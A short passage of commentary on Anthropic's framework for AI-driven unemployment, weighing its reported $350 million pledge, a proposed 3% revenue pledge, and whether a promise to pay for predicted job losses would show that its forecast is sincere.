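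The framework is also mostly about what governments should do. Anthropic pledged $350 million to help work on solutions, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*. Pledging 3% of its revenue, or about $1.4 billion a year at the second-quarter 2026 rate, would partly answer the criticism that Anthropic warns people about damage and leaves others to pay for it.

A promise by Anthropic to pay if the predicted job losses occur wouldn't prove that Amodei believes the forecast. A company that was exaggerating could make the same promise, because it would expect never to pay. Exaggerating would cost more if the company had to pay when the forecast proved wrong, but then Anthropic would profit from the job losses it had predicted.
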